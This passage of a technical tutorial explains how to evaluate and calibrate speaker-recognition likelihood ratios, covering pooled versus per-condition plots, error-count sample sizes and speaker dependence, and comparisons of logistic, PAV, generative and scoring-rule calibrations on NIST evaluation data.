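| Quiet room | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.75 |
| Car | 10% | 3% | 3.3 | 1.05 |
| Pooled | 20% | 2% | 10 | 0.90 |

In the pooled data, an output of 10 is ten times as probable for a target as for a non-target. The other output, 0.82, is also correct, because it occurs for 80% of targets and 98% of non-targets. The pooled actual and minimum curves therefore coincide at every operating point, even though the verifier is miscalibrated in each condition. For recordings from cars, an output of 10 overstates the evidence, and users with a threshold of 5 would do better without the verifier. In the quiet room, the same output understates the evidence, and a user with a threshold of 20 rejects trials that they should accept. An evaluator can find both faults by drawing a separate plot for each condition, although each plot will then have fewer trials.

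Pooling can also make a calibration fault look like poor discrimination. In the same Gaussian system, for example, one recording condition might add 2 to every LLR and another, equally common, might subtract 2. At x = 0, y would then be 0.22 for each condition and for the pooled set. No single threshold on the pooled outputs gives a lower y, so the gap at that point is zero, even though correcting each condition separately would reduce y to 0.13.

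Cumani, Silnova and colleagues (2025) observed this effect on real speech in *Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST SRE24*. NIST's 2024 evaluation included both telephone calls and the soundtracks of videos, in Arabic, English and French, and some trials compared recordings from different sources or in different languages. The test recordings were also shorter than before, according to Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025) in *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*. Cumani and colleagues fitted a separate scale and offset for each combination of sources. For one classifier, a pairwise support vector machine, this lowered the minimum cost from 0.606 to 0.572 with only the training data NIST prescribed, and from 0.430 to 0.397 with additional data.

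Calibrating each source separately can lower the minimum cost, which a single order-preserving calibration cannot do, because it changes how trials from different sources rank against each other. Part of what had looked like poor discrimination in the pooled results was therefore miscalibration between sources. The separate calibrations were fitted on data from the 2021 evaluation, which had different languages, so the team still needed an overall calibration fitted on 2024 development data.

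The final systems were well calibrated by the pooled measure. Under the prescribed training condition, the team's main entry had an actual cost of 0.530 and a minimum cost of 0.514, so calibration loss made up about 3% of the actual cost. With additional data, the costs were 0.387 and 0.380, and the loss was about 2%. NIST's two operating points are close together, so the results give little information about calibration at thresholds far from them.

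Wei, He and colleagues (2026), in *AMECxSV*, report actual costs at two effective priors that are further apart, 0.01 and 0.001. They tested on about 920,000 trials that often paired recordings in different languages.

| System | Equal error rate | Cllr | Actual cost, prior 0.01 | Actual cost, prior 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One raw score | 3.60% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same score, logistic calibration | 3.60% | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
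| Same score, PAV calibration | 3.60% | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Six scores | 2.15% | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Six scores, true language match and durations | 1.85% | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Six scores, predicted language match and durations | 2.07% | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.74 |

The raw score has a normalised Bayes error rate of 1.00 at priors of 0.01 and 0.001 because its scale is too small to reach the thresholds of 4.6 and 6.9, so the system rejects everything. The PAV and logistic calibrations of that score have the same equal error rate and, to two decimals, the same Cllr. PAV does slightly better at a prior of 0.01, but at 0.001 it reduces the default system's Bayes error rate by only 3%, compared with 27% for logistic calibration.

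The last three rows concern recording conditions. Wei and colleagues gave their calibration model the durations of the two recordings and information on whether the languages matched. The cost fell at both priors, although the uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval for the reduction of 0.02 to 0.37 at 0.001. They then replaced the true language information with the output of a language recogniser, which agreed with the truth on 78% of trials. The system still had a lower equal error rate, Cllr and cost at 0.01 than the one without any information about conditions, but its cost at 0.001 was higher (0.74 compared with 0.64). Wei and colleagues conclude that strict operating points require reliable language recognition. They do not report minimum costs, so calibration may be responsible for only part of the increase.

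### A wrong prior from the user

All these curves are drawn for a user whose prior is correct. A wrong prior moves the threshold but not the true weights of the errors. If the user overestimates the odds of a target by a factor of ten, the threshold is 2.3 too low, which has the same effect on decisions as adding 2.3 to every LLR.

For the calibrated Gaussian system at a true x of −4.6, overestimating the odds by a factor of ten raises y from 0.63 to 1.40. The user would do better to reject every trial, even though all the LLRs are correct. Doubled LLRs also give a y of 1.40 because in both cases a correct LLR of 2.3 is enough for acceptance. Underestimating the odds by a factor of ten raises the threshold to 6.9 and gives a y of about 0.80.

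The normalised plot of a system's own LLRs shows neither mistake, but an evaluator can add a constant to the LLRs and redraw the curve. The new curve shows the normalised error rate users would get at each true operating point if their prior log odds were too high by that constant.

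## How many trials calibration and evaluation need

The curves for the Gaussian system come from exact probabilities. An evaluator with real recordings has to count errors instead, and in any finite test set, each type of error disappears far enough along the horizontal axis. Moving left raises the threshold, and no false alarms remain once it passes the highest-scoring non-target trial. Moving right lowers the threshold until no misses remain. A larger test set moves these points further out but doesn't eliminate them.

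For a calibrated system, the false-alarm rate at operating point x cannot exceed exp(x), so N non-target trials give at most N × exp(x) false alarms on average. With 10,000 non-target trials, that is about ten at x = −6.9. Real systems usually run out of false alarms before x gets that low. The Gaussian system with σ = 3, for example, would average fewer than one at x = −6.9.

The curve then becomes misleading. K false alarms among N non-target trials add exp(−x) × K / N to y. As x decreases, this term grows while K stays the same and drops suddenly each time the threshold passes another non-target score, so the curve has a sawtooth shape. After the last drop, only the miss rate remains, and the curve runs smoothly at or below the default line. The system looks harmless there only because the test set produces no false alarms at those thresholds.

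### The rule of 30

Suppose that each of N non-target trials has the same probability p of causing a false alarm, independently of the others. The number of false alarms then follows a binomial distribution with mean Np and variance Np(1 − p). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative standard error:

sqrt(Np(1 − p)) / (Np) = sqrt((1 − p) / (Np)) ≈ 1 / sqrt(number of errors)

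The approximation is good when p is small. With 30 errors, the relative standard error is 1/√30, or about 0.18. A Gaussian variable falls within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time, and 1.645 × 0.18 is about 0.30. An evaluator can therefore be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed rate. If 3,000 trials produce 30 errors, the observed rate is 1% and the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.3%.

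This is called the rule of 30. Brümmer and de Villiers credit it to Doddington, as does *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a guide to testing systems that recognise people by voice, face or fingerprint. The usual reference is *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Doddington, Przybocki and colleagues, 2000), an overview of NIST's evaluations and their methods.

By the same formula, a margin of 50% requires 11 errors and a margin of 10% requires about 270 (the guide gives 260).

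Whether an error of 30% is small enough depends on the question. At an effective prior of 0.001, false alarms contribute only 0.10 to system A's y of 0.30, so a 30% error in their rate changes y by 0.03. For system B, false alarms contribute 1.00 to a y of 1.12. If that 1.00 comes from 30 false alarms in 30,000 non-target trials, the true y could easily be between 0.82 and 1.42, so the evaluator cannot conclude that B is worse than the default system. Reaching that conclusion would take about 190 false alarms at the same rate.

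If no errors occur in N independent trials, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the error rate p is at most 3/N. This is because the probability of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^N, which is close to exp(−Np) and falls to 5% when Np is 3. On the plot, a false-alarm rate of 3/N would add 3 × exp(−x) / N to y. With no false alarms at x = −6.9, the true y could therefore be 0.10 higher than the plotted one if there were 30,000 non-target trials, and 15 higher if there were 200.

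### The markers on the plot

The BOSARIS Toolkit can mark two points on the minimum curve. There are fewer than 30 false alarms to the left of one point and fewer than 30 misses to the right of the other. The toolkit counts these errors at the best threshold for each operating point, not at the Bayes threshold.

One part of NIST's 2010 evaluation had 708 target trials and 29,665 non-target trials. With these numbers, the Gaussian system with σ = 3 would make 30 false alarms, a rate of 0.10%, at a threshold of about 4.8, so the false-alarm marker is at about x = −4.8. Thirty misses are a rate of 4.2%, which puts the miss marker at about x = 0.7. NIST's new operating point, at x = −6.9, is well outside this range, and the system would make about two false alarms there.

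The markers depend only on how the system ranks the trials, so doubling every LLR doesn't move them. But the actual curve has its own error counts, which can be much larger. With doubled LLRs, the same system makes about 119 false alarms at x = −6.9, and its y of about 4.4 is clearly above 1, even though the point is far to the left of the marker. The minimum curve is still uncertain there, so the exact size of the calibration loss is too. Checking the counts behind both curves is therefore useful before dismissing a region.

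The toolkit also reports the point on the ROC convex hull where misses and false alarms are equal in number. In the Gaussian example, there are about 208 of each. Moving the threshold either way reduces one of the two counts. So if the count at this point is below 30, the two markers have crossed, and no operating point on the plot has enough errors of both types. Brümmer and de Villiers prefer to report a count here instead of a rate because users can see from a small count that there are too few errors.

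### Sample sizes and the shortage of 2010

The number of trials needed to measure an error rate is 30 divided by the expected rate. System A has a false-alarm rate of 0.0001 and a miss rate of 0.20, so measuring them takes 300,000 non-target trials but only 150 target trials. The next table gives the numbers for the Gaussian system.

| x | False-alarm rate | Non-target trials needed | Miss rate | Target trials needed |
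|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 450 | 6.7% | 450 |
| −2.3 | 1.2% | 2,600 | 23% | 130 |
| −4.6 | 0.12% | 25,000 | 51% | 58 |
| −6.9 | 0.007% | 415,000 | 79% | 38 |

Lowering the prior log-odds from −4.6 to −6.9 multiplies the required number of non-target trials by almost 17. A very good recogniser can need even more. At −6.9, the calibrated Gaussian system with an equal error rate of 0.1% would need about 2.3 million non-target trials and about 1,200 target trials.

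NIST had too few non-target trials in 2010 because, according to Brümmer and de Villiers, it had underestimated how many trials the new operating point required. At the false-alarm rates that Martin and Greenberg had expected, 29,665 non-target trials give only 3 to 30 false alarms, and each adds 0.034 to the normalised Bayes error-rate, y. NIST also provided an extended test, which used every possible pair of different speakers as a non-target trial and raised the total from 570,176 trials to 6,451,524.

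Developers lengthened their own trial lists in the same way. With S speakers and r recordings of each, pairing every recording with every other gives:

- S × r(r − 1) / 2 target trials
- r² × S(S − 1) / 2 non-target trials

The number of non-target trials grows with the square of the number of speakers. With three recordings each, 259 speakers give 777 target trials and about 300,000 non-target trials, which is enough for system A.

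Pairing on this scale also multiplies labelling errors. ABC found duplicate speaker numbers in the answer key for the 2008 telephone recordings. If one person appears under two numbers, the key labels pairs of recordings of the same voice as non-target trials, and when a good recogniser accepts them, they count as false alarms. In the example with 259 speakers, one such duplicate would create nine wrongly labelled trials. System A makes only about 30 genuine false alarms on the whole set, so one duplicate could raise its false-alarm rate by almost a third.

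The added pairs are not all equally hard either. In *The Effect of Target/Non-Target Age Difference on Speaker Recognition Performance*, Doddington used the extended 2010 trials to study pairs of speakers of different ages. The false-alarm rate was significantly lower for age differences of as little as five years, and about ten times lower for differences of forty years or more, although the effect varied in size with the system and test condition. If half of the pairs in a test set have a false-alarm rate a tenth of that of the others, the overall rate is 55% of the rate for the harder pairs. The evaluator then needs almost twice as many trials to collect 30 false alarms as with only the harder pairs, and a user whose impostors are all close in age to the people they imitate will see almost twice the measured rate.

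### Trials that share speakers

A more serious objection is that these trials reuse the same people. The rule of 30 assumes independent trials, but a person whose voice resembles many others causes false alarms in many trials, so thirty false alarms may come from only three or four people. Brümmer and de Villiers ask in a footnote whether different scores of the same speaker are independent. They leave the question open, but report that the rule has worked well for them in practice.

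*Biometric Testing Best Practices* calls the rule over-optimistic for this reason. Ten pairs of samples from each of a hundred people carry less information than one pair from each of a thousand. The standard formula for grouped data multiplies the variance of the error rate under independent trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same person. With 100 trials per person and a correlation of only 0.05, the variance is about six times as large and the standard error about 2.4 times as large.

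Avoiding reuse altogether would be worse. An evaluator would have to record 600,000 people to get 300,000 non-target trials in which no speaker appears twice. The guide notes that comparing every sample with every other gives a smaller uncertainty than using each person once, even though the comparisons are then dependent. It advises testers to recruit as many people as they can, and only then to collect enough samples from each to satisfy the rule. It also notes that once a test is large enough, bias in the choice of volunteers or the test environment matters more than the number of trials.

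Researchers at NIST measured the effect with the bootstrap. They drew a new set of trials at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the cost. They did this 2,000 times and used the standard deviation of the results to estimate the standard error.

Wu, Martin and colleagues (2010), in *Measurement Uncertainties in Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, drew individual trials in this way for 12 systems from the 2008 evaluation. This method assumes that the trials are independent. They suggested that the size of the data, roughly 20,000 target and 80,000 non-target trials, might have reduced the effect of dependence. As support, they showed that the bootstrap agreed with a known formula for the standard error of another measure, the area under the ROC curve. This is weak support because the formula also assumes independence, so the two methods would agree whether or not the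 trials were independent.

The group then changed the method to draw speakers first, followed by trials within each chosen speaker. Wu, Martin and colleagues (2012) applied this two-layer bootstrap to five systems in *Significance Test in Speaker Recognition Data Analysis with Data Dependency* and found standard errors between 4.5% and 9% of the cost. The five best systems in the earlier report had standard errors between 1.2% and 1.8%, though the earlier data set was larger.

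A direct comparison followed in Wu, Martin and colleagues (2014), *Measurement Uncertainties of Three Score Distributions and Two Thresholds with Data Dependency*, which covers 40 systems from the 2012 evaluation. The cost here is the average at the thresholds of 4.6 and 6.9. The two-layer method needed the same number of trials for every speaker, so about half of the trials had to go. These are the results for the best system:

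| | Trials assumed independent | Trials grouped by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Target trials | 41,897 | 18,430 |
| Non-target trials | 1,699,414 | 896,294 |
| Cost | 0.001724 | 0.001949 |
| Standard error | 0.000018 | 0.000172 |
| 95% margin, as a share of the cost | 2% | 17% |

Halving the number of trials should multiply the standard error by about 1.4. After allowing for this, the standard error of the grouped trials is still about 6.7 times as large. Across the 40 systems, the median 95% margin with grouping was 11.5%.

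The smaller standard error also seems wrong given how much the cost changed. If the trials were independent, dropping half of them at random would typically change the cost by about one standard error, or 0.000018. It changed by 0.000225, more than twelve times as much. Part of this change may be systematic, because Wu and colleagues dropped every speaker with too few trials rather than a random selection of speakers. Either way, the cost depends heavily on which speakers are in the test.

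A standard error 6.7 times as large means a variance about 44 times as large. If the variance of an error count grew by the same factor, the evaluator would need about 1,300 errors instead of 30 for a margin of 30%. Those errors would have to come from more speakers, since extra pairs of the same people add little information. The factor of 6.7 comes from one system and one way of grouping trials, so it is only a rough guide. It could be too low, because the trials were grouped only by the speaker in the training recording, although test speakers also appear in many trials.

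The difference between two systems' costs is easier to establish than either cost if both systems process the same trials, because a difficult speaker tends to raise both costs. In the 2012 report, two systems had costs of 0.0222 and 0.0290, with overlapping 95% intervals. Wu and colleagues took into account the correlation of 0.23 between the costs and obtained a standard error of about 0.0025 for the difference of 0.0068, and a p-value of 0.006. Wu and Kacker, in *Statistical Analysis for Speaker Recognition Evaluation With Data Dependence*, warn that ignoring a positive correlation makes real differences harder to detect.

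An evaluator can use the same resampling to put a confidence band around a normalised Bayes error-rate curve. They draw speakers and then trials, recompute the curve each time, and shade the range that contains 90% of the curves at each operating point. Wei and colleagues had a large test set, but the interval they reported for the benefit of knowing the recording conditions was still wide, which shows why such bands would be useful.

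### Data for calibration

Brümmer and de Villiers apply the same rule to the data used to fit a calibration. The calibrated system should make at least 30 misses and 30 false alarms on the calibration set at every operating point of interest. Whatever the method, the correct LLR for a high score depends on how many non-target trials score that high. If none do, the calibration can only extrapolate from lower scores.

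The Gaussian system shows why about 30 errors can be enough. If the calibration near a threshold of 6.9 depends on 30 independent non-target trials, the likelihood ratio there is uncertain by about 30%, so the LLR may be off by about 0.3. Overstating every LLR by 0.3 raises y at x = −6.9 only from 0.860 to 0.865, because small movements around the best threshold hardly change the total error. With only three non-target trials, the LLR could easily be off by 1. Overstating every LLR by 1 raises y to 0.94, which removes more than half of the system's advantage over the default system.

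### Comparing the calibration set with the evaluation set

Plotting the curves for the calibration and evaluation recordings side by side, as Brümmer and de Villiers did for 2008 and 2010, helps find the cause of a gap on the evaluation set. The comparison works best when the plot includes the minimum curves and markers of both sets.

| Calibration set | Evaluation set | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
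| Small gap, fewer than 30 errors of one type | Large gap, plenty of errors | Too little calibration data |
| Small gap, plenty of errors | Large gap, plenty of errors | Changed recording conditions |
| Small gap, plenty of errors | Sawtooth, or a gap only beyond a marker | Too little evaluation data |
| Large gap, plenty of errors | Large gap at the same operating points | A calibration function that does not fit the scores |

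A small gap between the actual and minimum curves on the calibration set is weak evidence of good calibration, because the calibration was trained on those labels. PAV always has a gap of zero there, even when it overfits, as it did on data from the 2012 evaluation. If the evaluation set has a higher minimum curve than the calibration set, its recordings or speakers are probably harder to tell apart.

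At an operating point where the calibration set has only a few errors, too little calibration data and changed conditions can both produce a small gap on the calibration set and a large one on the evaluation set. To tell them apart, the developer can fit the calibration on half of the calibration speakers and plot the curves for the other half. Conditions are the same in both halves, so a large gap on the second half suggests too little data, while a small one makes changed conditions the more likely explanation. The split has to be by speaker, since otherwise the same voices appear in both halves. However, half the speakers give only about a quarter of the non-target pairs, so each half has fewer false alarms than the whole set and may have too few to check the operating point in question.

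Beyond the markers of the evaluation set, the comparison cannot identify the cause of a gap. The perfectly calibrated Gaussian system tested on 200 non-targets had a gap of about 0.4 there by chance. Dependence between trials also makes the region between the markers less reliable than it looks. If most of the false alarms come from a few speakers, a gap may reflect those speakers rather than a change in recording conditions. Removing one speaker at a time and redrawing the curve shows whether this has happened.

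### Calibrating with a handful of speakers

Sometimes there is too little data to observe 30 errors of each type. In a forensic case, the large speech collections may differ too much from the recordings in question, which leaves only a few suitable speakers. *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting* (2014) proposes a method for this situation and compares it with the usual method.

Both methods assume that the scores of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. The usual "plug-in" method estimates the means and variances from the available scores and then treats them as exact. The Bayesian method takes all plausible values of these parameters into account. It averages the probability of the new score over them, separately for each hypothesis, and then divides one average by the other:

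likelihood ratio = average of P(score | target, parameters) / average of P(score | non-target, parameters)

Averaging turns each Gaussian into a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails when there are few scores. With nine target scores and almost no prior information about the parameters, the averaged probability density at four standard deviations from the mean of the target scores is about 23 times the plug-in value. A score there looks practically impossible for a target under the plug-in method, but only unusual after averaging. With 405 scores, the density is about 1.2 times the plug-in value, so the two methods nearly agree.

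The experiment used scores from one recogniser in ABC's entry for the 2012 evaluation. Calibration data came from older recordings of 3 or 10 speakers, with three recordings of each. By the pairing formula, 3 speakers give 9 target and 27 non-target scores, and 10 speakers give 30 target and 405 non-target scores. The test scores came from the 2012 evaluation. For each number of speakers, the experiment averaged the error rates over 1,000 random selections and plotted them against the prior log odds, together with the error rate of the prior alone.

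With 3 speakers, the Bayesian method had clearly lower error rates than the plug-in method, but the difference was much smaller with 10. When data were scarce, the plug-in LLRs were too extreme, while the Bayesian LLRs moved closer to zero, which is the safer direction. The averages over 1,000 choices of speakers do not show how far off either method's LLRs can be after a single unlucky choice of three, which is the risk in an actual case.

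*Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting* also argues against giving a court a range of LLRs instead of one number. A court that wants to update its prior odds needs a single likelihood ratio. If an expert simulates many small databases, calculates the plug-in LLR with each, and reports the mean and standard deviation, the mean is generally not the right LLR, because the average of the logarithm of a ratio differs from the logarithm of a ratio of averages. The court cannot use the standard deviation to correct the mean.

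The Bayesian ratio is correct only if the calibration scores and the score in the case come from the same distributions. In the experiment, the distributions shifted slightly between the older recordings and the 2012 ones, and neither method could correct for that.

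## What the plot shows about calibration methods

A developer whose LLRs have the wrong scale or offset can correct them by passing every score through a fixed function. The simplest is a straight line:

LLR = A × score + B

In a straight-line calibration, the slope A corrects the scale of the scores and the intercept B corrects their offset. The BOSARIS Toolkit can fit either a straight line or pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) to labelled trials, and Brümmer and de Villiers report that the straight line usually does better on new data. However, a straight line tends to do well in one region of the normalised Bayes error-rate plot and worse in others, and the developer has to choose that region when fitting the line.

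### Logistic regression and its weight

The standard way to find A and B is prior-weighted logistic regression. The developer picks a weight w between 0 and 1, and an optimiser searches for the A and B that minimise

(w / T) × sum over targets of log(1 + exp(−LLR − τ)) + ((1 − w) / N) × sum over non-targets of log(1 + exp(LLR + τ))

Here T and N are the numbers of target and non-target trials, and τ is the log odds of w. Each term is the negative logarithm of the posterior probability that a user with prior w would assign to the correct class. Dividing by T and N removes the effect of the training set's class proportions, so w determines the weight of each class instead.

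The weight w determines which trials influence the line. In this formula, a non-target trial pulls on its own LLR in proportion to the posterior probability that it is a target. With w = 0.5, this posterior is about 1 for a non-target with an LLR of 9.2 and 0.5 for one with an LLR of zero, so the first pulls twice as hard. With w = 0.001, the posteriors are 0.91 and 0.001, so the first pulls about 900 times as hard. The fit then depends mostly on the few non-targets that could cause false alarms at a strict threshold. A developer with a single application in mind can therefore set w to that application's effective prior.

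### A straight line from two means and a variance

Logistic regression has no formula for the answer, so the optimiser has to approach it in steps. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer found a shortcut using the relations between the two Gaussian distributions of a calibrated system. If the scores of both classes are Gaussian with the same variance v, those relations fix the line completely:

A = (m1 − m0) / v

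B = −A × (m1 + m0) / 2

where m1 is the mean target score and m0 the mean non-target score. Morrison gives an example with means of 6 and 3 and a variance of 1. The slope is 3 and the offset −13.5, and the resulting LLRs are those of the familiar Gaussian system with μ = 4.5 and σ = 3.

In real data the two variances differ, so van Leeuwen and Brümmer set v to a weighted average of them, with weight w on the target variance and 1 − w on the non-target variance. They tested the method with w = 0.5 on 25 lists of trials that combined speech segments of five lengths, from 5 seconds to a full side of a conversation. They fitted the line on 427,375 trials from NIST's 2008 evaluation and tested it on about 10 million from 2010. The mean Cllr, the overall cost measure, was 0.375, compared with 0.376 for logistic regression. Order-preserving recalibration could have lowered the mean to 0.370 at best,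 so both methods left little room for improvement by this measure. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer still do not recommend the method for general use, because they expect it to fail when the scores are far from Gaussian.

The formulas make it easy to see what the weight does across the plot. Take the simulated scores of Brümmer and de Villiers again, with targets of mean 3 and standard deviation 2 and non-targets of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correct map from score to LLR is a curve here, because the two spreads differ. With unlimited training data, the shortcut gives these normalised error rates:

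| Weight w | Slope A | y at x = −6.9 | y at x = −2.3 | y at x = 0 | y at x = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0007 | 2.99 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 1.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 1.10 |
| 0.92 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| Correct curve | varies | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The smallest weight gives a steep line that is almost perfect at strict thresholds, but at x = 2.3 it would lead to 51% more errors than the default system. The largest weight comes closest to the correct curve at x = 2.3 but is useless at x = −6.9. All three lines agree at x = 0 because the formula for B places an LLR of zero halfway between the two means for every weight. More training data would not improve any of the three lines, since no straight line can follow the curve.

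### Three weights on the 2012 data

In *A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations for speaker recognition*, Brümmer and colleagues found the same pattern in real scores from one recogniser in ABC's entry for NIST's 2012 evaluation. The recogniser summarised each recording as an i-vector, a list of numbers from a statistical model of speech, and used PLDA to compare the i-vectors. Neural networks have since replaced that statistical model, so the results describe an older generation of systems.

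The calibration data were about 42 million scores from male speakers in NIST's evaluations between 2004 and 2010. Of these, 0.07% (roughly 29,000) came from target trials. The test used about 9 million trials of male speakers from 2012, of which 0.1% were targets. Brümmer and colleagues cut off the horizontal axis where the best threshold gave fewer than 30 errors of either type.

They fitted straight lines with weights of 0.0007, 0.5 and 0.92, which correspond to x = −7.3, 0 and 2.4. The smallest weight is the share of targets in the training data, so a developer who does not reweight the trials gets this line. They fitted each line twice, by logistic regression and by the closed-form method.

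With either method, each weight gave good results near its own operating point and higher error rates elsewhere, so a small weight worked well on the left of the plot and a large one on the right. Logistic regression did better than the closed-form method near x = 0, and its results on the right depended less on the weight. This is a reason to prefer logistic regression. The 2013 experiment had not revealed it, because the two methods' mean Cllr values were nearly identical, but that experiment used different data.

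This limitation has little effect on a system with one known application. It matters when users with very different priors, such as a bank and an archive investigator, share a verifier, because no single weight will suit both.

### Curved maps

Brümmer and colleagues then replaced the straight line with four kinds of curve, none of which needs a weight. On the same test data, PAV gave very good calibration everywhere except at the extreme left of the plot. As always with PAV, there was no gap on the training data.

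They attribute it to overtraining. At the strictest thresholds, the training data may have contained too few false alarms for a method that can choose any rising function. Thirty false alarms in 9 million test trials is a rate of about 3.3 per million. At that rate, the 42 million training scores would contain about 140, which satisfies the rule of 30 for a method that fits two numbers to all the data. But PAV divides those 140 into separate pools, each with its own LLR, and many of the false alarms may come from the same few speakers.

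PAV assigns LLRs only to the scores it was trained on, so it also needs an addition to handle new scores. A developer can interpolate between neighbouring training scores, but not beyond the highest or lowest one. In the earlier example with ten trials, the highest non-target score was 4 and the target at 6 received an infinite LLR. A new recording that scores 7 would also get an infinite LLR, so the system would accept it at every threshold. If it is a non-target, it adds exp(−x) / N to y however far left the plot extends. Morrison avoids infinite values by adding a small artificial count to each class. The LLR is still the same for every score above the highest non-target score in the training data, even when a higher score is stronger evidence.

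The remaining three curves come from generative calibrators, which fit a probability distribution to the scores of each class and take the logarithm of the ratio. They differ in the shapes they allow:

| Distribution | Parameters per class | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2 | location and scale |
| Student's t | 3 | location, scale and tail thickness |
| Normal-inverse-Gaussian | 4 | location, scale, tail thickness and skewness |

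Two Gaussians with separate variances give a quadratic map, which the developer can calculate from just the mean and variance of each class. The other two distributions require a numerical search. For the normal-inverse-Gaussian distribution, the first optimiser got stuck at points that were not solutions, so Brümmer and colleagues had to switch to a more elaborate one. The second optimiser was too slow on 42 million scores until they ran part of the calculation on a random 1% of the non-targets.

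The three generative methods differed mainly at the extreme left of the plot. The normal-inverse-Gaussian did best there and the t distribution did worst, even though it has one more parameter than the Gaussian. Brümmer and colleagues speculate that this is because real score distributions are lopsided but a t distribution is symmetric, so fitting one long tail thickens both and makes the other tail wrong. The Gaussian, they suggest, in effect ignores the tails because it has no parameter for their thickness.

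Fitting a distribution with thick tails can cause large errors at strict thresholds. Suppose the non-target scores have a long tail on the low side only, which leads the calibration method to fit a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, whose tails are moderately thick. Five scale units above the centre, its density is about 1,200 times that of a Gaussian with the same location and scale. If the upper tail is in fact Gaussian, the LLR for a score there will be about 7 too low, and a user with a threshold of 6.9 will reject targets with very strong evidence in their favour.

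Brümmer and colleagues hesitate to recommend the normal-inverse-Gaussian method before anyone has tried it on several other data sets. They also note that the score distributions shifted slightly between the training and test data. This complicates every explanation of the results at the extreme left of the plot, where a small shift in the non-target scores changes the false-alarm rate by a large factor. Their broader conclusion, that curved maps stayed accurate over a wider range of operating points than straight lines, is better supported, but this advantage came from a very large training set.

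### Changing the training objective

A developer can also keep the straight line and change the penalty minimised when fitting it. In 2012, Doddington showed that a version of logistic regression that ignored low scores could benefit applications with strict thresholds. Brümmer and Doddington then looked for a similar gain among proper scoring rules, which are penalties that reward honest probabilities, in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013).

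Every such rule is equivalent to a weighted mixture of accept-or-reject decisions at different thresholds. Brümmer and Doddington used a family of rules with two parameters, α and β. Raising α reduces the importance of low thresholds, and raising β reduces the importance of high ones. These are the four members they tried, without constant factors and with q as the posterior probability of a target:

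| Rule | α | β | Penalty for a target | Penalty for a non-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting | ½ | ½ | √((1 − q) / q) | √(q / (1 − q)) |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 1 | −log q | −log(1 − q) |
| Asymmetric | 2 | 1 | 1 − q | −log(1 − q) − q |
| Brier | 2 | 2 | (1 − q)² | q² |

The logarithmic rule is ordinary logistic regression. It is weak at strict thresholds because lowering w spreads the emphasis as well as moving it. With w = 0.001, the formula gives almost equal importance to every threshold from 0 to 6.9. The Brier rule's emphasis peaks at about 6.2 and fades quickly below that, while the asymmetric rule's emphasis peaks at 6.9. The boosting rule's emphasis stays centred on zero whatever the weight.

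The scores again came from an i-vector recogniser in ABC's 2012 entry, this time for both sexes. Brümmer and Doddington fitted separate lines for men and women on about 120 million scores from 2,019 speakers, and tested the lines on about 80 million trials from 2012. They measured NIST's cost for that year, the average of y at thresholds of 4.59 and 6.91.

With each method at its best weight, both rules with α = 2 reached a lower cost than logistic regression. Their costs also stayed near the minimum over a wider range of weights, so choosing a slightly wrong weight would do less harm. The boosting rule did very poorly, with a cost of 0.65, which Brümmer and Doddington blame on its vulnerability to outliers. With w = 0.5, the penalty for a target trial with an LLR of −20 is 4 times the penalty for one with an LLR of zero under the Brier rule, 29 times under the logarithmic rule, and about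 22,000 times under the boosting rule. One mislabelled trial could therefore shift the whole fitted line under the boosting rule.

Brümmer and Doddington compared the calibrated LLRs with the ideal ones that PAV finds from the true test labels. The Brier rule came closer to the ideal than logistic regression at high thresholds, but was further from it at low ones. A straight line that works at a threshold of 6.9 has to lose some accuracy at other thresholds, whichever rule produced it.

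PAV trained on the development scores, with interpolation for new scores, did about as well as the best rules. This is consistent with its failure in the 2014 comparison, because NIST's cost covers only two thresholds and the failure occurred only at the extreme left of the plot.

Brümmer and Doddington warn that the advantage of rules with α above 1 may disappear with small training sets, other recognisers or applications with different thresholds. Rules that concentrate on a few high thresholds rely on fewer trials. They expect the risk of overtraining to grow if developers use such rules to train more complex systems, whereas the logarithmic rule helps to prevent overtraining because it emphasises a broader range of thresholds.

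### Smaller data sets

Few developers have tens of millions of scores. Morrison compared methods using far fewer, with forensic laboratories in mind, and added a new method called bi-Gaussianized calibration. It first estimates the σ of a calibrated Gaussian system that performs as well as the training scores do. It then converts each score by rank, giving the two classes equal weight. For example, a score that lies above 90% of the training scores becomes the LLR that lies above 90% of the Gaussian system's combined output. The resulting mapping from scores to LLRs is a smooth, rising curve.

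The methods had very similar Cllr values on data that had not been used to fit them:

| Data | Logistic regression | PAV | Bi-Gaussianized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal Gaussians | 0.213 | 0.220 | 0.216 |
| Simulated, one skewed class | 0.134 | 0.137 | 0.140 |
| Voice recordings, 61 speakers | 0.172 | 0.168 | 0.172 |
| Glass fragments, 320 sources | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

A single data set of this size cannot show which method performs best, so Morrison also repeated the Gaussian simulation with 1,000 training sets. Whether each set had 50 or 100 sources, PAV tended to have the highest Cllr. Logistic regression typically did slightly better than the new method but occasionally did much worse.

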